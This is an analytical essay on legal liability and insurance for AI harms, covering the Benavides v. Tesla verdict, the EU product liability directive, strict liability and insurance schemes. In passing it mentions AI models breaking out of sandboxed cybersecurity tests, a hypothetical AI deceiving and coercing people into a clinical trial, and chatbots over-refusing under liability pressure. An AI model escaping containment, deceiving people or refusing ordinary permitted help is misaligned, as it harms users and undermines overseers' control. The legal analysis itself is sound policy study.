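When the evidence shows what several parties did, a jury can divide responsibility between them. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the driver, George McGee, was bending down to find a dropped phone when his Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. In August 2025, jurors found Tesla 33% responsible, according to CBT News. The $243 million verdict against Tesla rested on that division and consisted of $19.5 million in compensation for the estate of Naibel Benavides Leon, $23.1 million for Dillon Angulo, who survived, and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with both families.

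After the judge upheld the verdict, Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber filed a brief in July 2026 urging the court to throw out the verdict.

Dividing damages makes it less important to find a single culprit, because a defendant can be liable without paying for the whole loss. But the loss is divided among parties whose fault the claimant has proved, and the patient in the triage case cannot prove that anyone was at fault. The jurors in *Benavides* knew what McGee had been doing and had heard evidence about how Tesla designed and marketed Autopilot. Without similar evidence, jurors in the triage case would have no basis for choosing 33% over 10% or 60%.

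### Dropping the condition

Strict liability would avoid the question of which company was at fault. In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck (2014) proposed it for driverless car accidents that nobody could reasonably attribute to a defect in design or manufacture. He worried, though, that the car's manufacturer would bear the entire cost even if a supplier's sensor or code was the real cause. Without proof that the component was defective, the manufacturer almost certainly could not recover anything from the supplier.

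Vladeck's solution adapts "common enterprise" liability, under which American courts hold related companies jointly liable for one another's conduct. The courts look for signs such as shared offices, shared officers and mixed funds. Vladeck would drop the requirements that the companies function jointly and that at least one of them did wrong. They would only need to have worked toward a common end, such as designing, programming and building a driverless car. The injured person could collect the full amount from any of them, and the companies could agree by contract how to split it.

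This fits the triage case less well than it fits a car manufacturer that chooses its suppliers. A developer and a fine-tuner might well share a common end if the developer helped adapt the model for hospitals. But a developer that published a general-purpose model for anyone to download has a much weaker connection to triage than a sensor maker has to a car. If a download alone were enough for joint liability, the developer would be liable for products it had never heard of. If it were not, the patient could still sue the fine-tuner without identifying the source of the failure, but compensation would depend on whether the fine-tuner could pay.

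The European Union has chosen a different form of joint liability, based on defects. Directive 2024/2853 treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and its rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. National laws may still differ on some points, including whether a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

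Under the directive, the patient would have to show that the triage tool was defective (roughly, less safe than people are entitled to expect) and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. She could sue the tool's manufacturer, probably the fine-tuner, and possibly the developer as the maker of a defective component. If the manufacturer were outside the EU, she could also sue its importer or authorised representative. If several of these parties were liable for the same damage, each would be liable for all of it.

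A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. Fine-tuning could qualify if it changed the model's purpose in a way the developer's risk assessment had not foreseen and also created a new hazard or increased the risk. A hospital that retrained the tool itself could therefore become a manufacturer. The developer keeps control, in the directive's sense, if it authorises the change or can still supply updates. A developer that sells fine-tuning through its own servers is therefore more exposed to liability than one that has published its weights and stopped supporting the model.

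The modifier has a defence if it proves that the defect lies in a part that its modification did not affect. This makes sense for a machine with a replaced motor but is much harder to apply to a fine-tuned model. Betley and colleagues found that training on code changed answers about unrelated subjects, so a fine-tuner might struggle to prove that any part of the model's behaviour was unaffected.

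Article 10 of the directive comes closest to res ipsa loquitur. A court must presume that a product is defective in any of three situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage

The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that what is presumed is at least likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions, none of which depends on who had exclusive control.

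Rating a woman with chest pain and a numb arm as a minor case might count as an obvious malfunction. If it did not, the patient could argue that the tool was too complex for her to prove the defect in the ordinary way. She would still have to show that a defect was likely. The fine-tuner could then raise a version of the base-rate objection, arguing that even a tool as safe as people are entitled to expect will occasionally misjudge a patient.

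Under the directive, a clinician who follows the tool's advice is not liable, and neither is a hospital that only uses the tool, so the patient would need to bring any claim against them under other national rules. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity. If the fine-tuner had built its product on such a model, it would be liable for defects in the model as well as in its own work, and the patient could not turn to the model's developer if the fine-tuner went bankrupt.

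## Strict liability and insurance as alternatives, and their effect on developers

Liability rules affect how much developers spend on safety before an accident, as well as who pays after it. Suppose a developer is about to release a model with a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 billion accident. Testing that costs $2 million would cut the chance to 0.04% and the expected harm from $10 million to $4 million, so a reasonable developer would do it.

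Whether a developer tests its system depends on the damages it expects to pay if it doesn't. Suppose skipping the tests would lead to accidents that cause $10 million in harm. If courts hold a careless developer liable only 10% of the time, because claimants can rarely prove what went wrong, it expects to pay $1 million, which is less than the tests cost. If res ipsa loquitur raises the figure to 50%, it expects to pay $5 million, which is more than the tests cost, so it tests. Under strict liability, it would also test, because it would have to pay for every accident.

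| Rule | Developer's expected cost if it skips the tests | Developer's expected cost if it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with liability 10% of the time | $1 million | $2 million |
| Negligence with res ipsa, with liability 50% of the time | $5 million | $2 million |
| Strict liability | $10 million | $6 million |

The two negligence rows assume that courts never hold a careful developer liable by mistake. The base-rate objection gives some reason to doubt this. But suppose courts applying res ipsa held careful developers liable half the time too. A developer that tested would expect to pay $2 million for the tests and $2 million in damages, which is still less than the $5 million it would expect to pay without testing. Much as under strict liability, it would test because testing prevents accidents. An inference that cannot separate careful developers from careless ones is unfair to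 the careful ones, but it can still improve safety.

### Whether to release at all

Under strict liability, a developer that has done the tests still pays for the remaining $4 million of expected harm. This affects its activity level, meaning how much of a risky activity it does, as distinct from how carefully it does it. Suppose the developer expects to earn $5 million from the model before paying for tests or damages. Under a negligence rule that works well, it tests, releases the model and keeps $3 million. Under strict liability, it would lose $1 million, so it does not release the model.

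If that $5 million is the whole benefit of the model, strict liability gives the better result, because tests and accidents together cost $6 million. But if users gain another $3 million that the developer cannot charge for, the release is worth $8 million and strict liability has blocked a useful product.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this problem is manageable. He wants developers to pay for the risks that advanced AI imposes on everyone else. If their products have benefits they can't charge for, he would have governments reward those benefits through grants, tax credits or prizes. He doubts that excusing developers from liability for some of the harm they cause is a sensible way to subsidise them. He expects many developers to find ways to reduce risk with little downside for users.

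Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change what a developer trains its model to do. For example, a chatbot might answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If its developer must pay whenever somebody uses an answer to harm themselves, the developer will make the chatbot refuse too often, however large the subsidy. Only a subsidy for giving that kind of answer would help, and he thinks legislatures are unlikely to create anything so detailed. He adds that liability has probably already driven some useful vaccines off the market.

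Ramakrishnan's objection is strongest for everyday advice, where the benefits are spread over millions of people who may pay little or nothing. It is weaker for a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon, because ordinary users lose much less when the model refuses those requests. He himself regards the ability to design new pathogens as plausibly "abnormally dangerous", unlike the ability to send emails efficiently.

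Liability's effect on how much a technology is used can also favour leniency. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends strict liability for some AI harms but possibly lighter rules for demonstrably safer technologies, such as future autonomous vehicles. If driverless cars crash less than the human drivers they replace, a rule that keeps them off the road could increase crashes.

### The case for strict liability

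Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for new safety measures. Suppose a developer has taken reasonable care, $4 million of expected harm remains, and $1 million of research would halve that harm. A strictly liable developer would save $2 million in expected damages by doing the research. Under negligence it would save nothing, because it already owes nothing for harm that occurs despite reasonable care. Res ipsa does not give careful developers this incentive, except where courts wrongly hold them liable.

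Weil emphasizes this point because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. He also thinks strict liability would be easier for courts to apply, since they would not have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. A longer article is due in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027.

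Deven Desai, a professor of business law, thinks American courts may already have a suitable rule in strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting (*The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI*, The Conversation, 2026). The rule goes back to the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), which held that anyone who keeps a thing "likely to do mischief if it escapes" does so at their own peril. Desai would apply it when a company loses control of an AI system that is supposed to stay in a sandbox, isolated from other computers. He thinks developers' own warnings about their models would strengthen such a claim.

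The rule does not cover activities in common usage, so Desai thinks it has the best prospects in cases about rogue systems that most people cannot use. The Claude models that broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests fit the rule much better than a hospital's triage tool does.

Ramakrishnan sees difficulties in applying the rule even to dangerous models. American courts have generally refused to apply it to companies that sell dangerous items rather than use them. He also expects dangerous capabilities to spread as more developers acquire them, which could bring them within the common-usage exception. The distinction between sellers and users matters less when the developer runs the model itself, as in the Claude tests. But Desai's approach looks quite uncertain once the developer has sold access to thousands of businesses.

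### Different rules for different systems

Some scholars want strict liability for all AI harms. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, objects that AI activities are too varied for a single rule. A treadmill with AI features does not pose the same risk as an AI demolition robot, and negligence and product liability have long adapted to new technologies. He also argues that no current theory of tort law justifies a stricter rule just because AI caused the harm. He would address potential catastrophes through legislation for particular activities, and expects insurance to compensate many people whose injuries involve no legal wrong. His objections to a rule for all AI are good, but they are weaker against Weil, whose main concern is the most advanced systems.

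Casey and Dickinson both point out that existing product liability law is "strict" mostly in name for defective designs. In many American states, the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which means comparing costs and benefits much as in negligence. In the $10 billion example, the claimant would have to identify the safer design that the missing tests would have led to, which is the same difficulty that res ipsa is supposed to solve.

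Malfunction claims are closer to true strict liability, but they may discourage safety features. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) explains that the Third Restatement treats a departure from the manufacturer's evident intentions as a malfunction. Developers usually write safety goals as things to prevent, such as "do not crash", so every crash counts as a malfunction, even if no design could have avoided it. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures and proposes asking instead whether the product was more dangerous than consumers would expect after an adequate warning.

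In *Untangling AI Liability* (February 2026), Abraham and Sharkey conclude that no single rule will work, and that the choice among negligence, product liability, strict liability and new legislation should depend on the application and the type of harm. They are less worried about opacity than most writers on the subject, because a court can ask whether a company acted reasonably, or whether a design was defective, without reconstructing how the model reached its output. If they are right, claimants will need res ipsa less often. They worry more about whether courts will accept such variety, because accident law has been moving towards uniform standards for centuries.

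The arithmetic above supports a mixed approach, with strict liability for activities that mostly benefit the developer and negligence for those that mostly benefit other people. One company can easily engage in both kinds of activity. An internal cybersecurity test mainly benefits the developer running it, while a free medical chatbot may be worth far more to its users than it earns for its developer.

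### What developers investigate and disclose

Casey expects res ipsa to make manufacturers disclose information. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Both could be right, because Casey is concerned with what happens after an accident and Ramakrishnan largely with what happens before one.

Suppose the developer in the example could discover the 0.1% risk only by testing. Under ordinary negligence, staying ignorant costs it $1 million in expected damages. If it tests, it has to spend $2 million and may create documents that help a claimant prove carelessness, so ignorance is cheaper. Res ipsa can reverse this by raising the cost of ignorance to $5 million, provided that a good testing record helps the developer rebut the inference. The developer would then want to keep records of successful tests but would be much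 less willing to record problems it had not solved.

Strict liability gives developers more reason to investigate their models. A claimant does not need to prove carelessness, so a worrying test result does less damage in court, and finding the problem can save the developer $6 million. The developer may still prefer not to publish the result, because it could help victims prove that the model caused their injuries. Ramakrishnan's warning about disclosure therefore applies under every liability regime, but the incentive to avoid finding problems is strongest when negligence is hard to prove.

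He wants regulation before harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts empowered to check that developers are properly investigating and reducing risks. Weil accepts a supporting role for regulation but doubts that officials can keep detailed safety rules up to date, because they understand the technology less well than the companies do. His doubt is a stronger argument against prescribing specific safety measures than against checking whether a company has looked for dangers at all.

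The Trump administration has so far preferred liability to new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks existing liability laws would be more effective. In October 2026 the administration's AI task force also told developers to immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A duty to report incidents does not cover risks that a developer has only begun to suspect or has chosen not to look for.

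### Developers that cannot pay

The figures so far assume a developer that can pay $10 billion. A developer with only $1 billion in assets is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full damages and so isn't fully deterred by liability for them. Even under strict liability, it expects to pay $1 million if it skips the tests and $0.4 million if it does them. Testing saves it only $0.6 million, which is less than the tests cost, so it doesn't test. Res ipsa doesn't lead it to test either, because avoiding a 50% chance of losing all its assets after an accident is worth only $0.5 million. Under strict liability, the developer would need about $3.3 billion in assets before the tests were worth paying for.

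To account for harms too large for any company to pay for, Weil would award punitive damages in smaller cases that might have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that uses deception and coercion to recruit people for a clinical trial. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

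That sum gives the right incentive only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If such systems caused a smaller accident one time in ten, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The punitive award would have to be $20 billion, which many developers could not pay either. Weil acknowledges that his approach works badly if these smaller accidents are unlikely. He also recognises that existing law usually requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and that juries would have difficulty estimating the size of a catastrophe that never happened.

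He would therefore also require developers to carry insurance whose coverage increases with their models' potentially dangerous capabilities. If an insurer covered the whole $10 billion, it would expect to pay out $10 million for an untested model and $4 million for a tested one. Those would be the fair premiums, ignoring overheads, so the developer would again save $6 million by testing. But if the insurer charged the same premium either way, the developer would save nothing by testing and would have less reason to do it, a problem economists call moral hazard.

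The requirement matters because a developer with $1 billion in assets would not buy this policy voluntarily. Insurance and testing together would cost it $6 million, while its expected liability without either would be only $1 million.

### When insurers make companies safer

American nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how nuclear insurers send specialised engineers to inspect power stations and share their recommendations with the owners. The utilities also have their own mutual insurer, whose members must join an industry safety body. When one utility did not act on its warnings, that body took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

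Insurance does not always reduce risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, rewarded box-ticking or encouraged companies to hide information. Insurance makes people safer only when the insurer's pricing and monitoring reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it. Trout thinks this is most likely for catastrophes that injure bystanders. Companies already have a reason to protect customers, who can abandon a product that hurts them, but bystanders have no such influence.

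Trout therefore opposes a broad insurance requirement covering routine AI harms. He prefers a narrow one for catastrophes, with a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers. Without competitors, the insurer would be less tempted to undercharge and have more reason to pay for safety research. He would not let a developer satisfy the requirement through its own insurance subsidiary. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, though he says it did not fund the research.

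Trout proposes combining this insurance with strict, limited and exclusive liability. He would make developers strictly liable because they can usually prevent catastrophes at the lowest cost. Under exclusive liability, victims could claim only against the developer, which would reduce litigation and allow insurers to offer more cover. Victims would also not have to argue over whether the developer, the fine-tuner or the hospital was to blame. However, the fine-tuner and the hospital would have less reason to be careful, although Trout expects their influence to shrink as models become more autonomous.

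The liability cap is the most controversial part. Trout argues that a company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap well above those assets, backed by compulsory insurance, would increase its real exposure. In the example, a $5 billion cap would make testing worth $3 million to an insured developer, which is enough to justify it, but a $3 billion cap would make it worth only $1.8 million. Trout suggests that a cap far above about $200 billion would reduce activity without making developers more careful.

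Weil rejects the nuclear model because it leaves the public to bear losses above the liability limit. He argues that engineers knew how to make nuclear power stations safe, but nobody knows how to make the most advanced AI safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. In principle, this gives developers a stronger incentive to prevent those outcomes than the nuclear model does, but it requires insurers willing to cover the losses or investors willing to put up the money instead.

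### The insurance market in 2026

For now, most insurers are moving away from covering AI risks. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damages, and PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report that regulators approved more than 80% of those requests. One exclusion proposed by the insurer W.R. Berkley would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because a claimant alleged that it had used AI.

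Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, finds a small specialist market growing alongside these exclusions. Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool and now insures its performance, and underwriters at Beazley ask about a customer's AI governance before offering cover. But specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of total cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

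Insurance on this scale can give the developer in the example very little incentive to test. An insurer covering $300 million would save only $180,000 in expected payouts if the developer tested, so it could not offer a discount close to the $2 million cost of testing.

Insurers are understandably cautious about covering AI. They normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times, but a fault in one widely used model could harm thousands of customers at once. They also struggle to find out how a business uses AI, and have little claims history to base prices on. Allen compares this to selling fire insurance without knowing whether wood burns more easily than brick. Yet in a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% said they needed cover for AI risks.

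Allen worries that businesses will treat an uninsurable activity almost as if it were illegal. A blanket insurance exclusion could therefore reduce AI use without rewarding more careful use. He recommends better sharing of incident data and a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, similar to the one for terrorism. A backstop could lead insurers to offer much larger policies, but if developers paid nothing for it, taxpayers would bear the part of the risk that liability already fails to make developers pay for.
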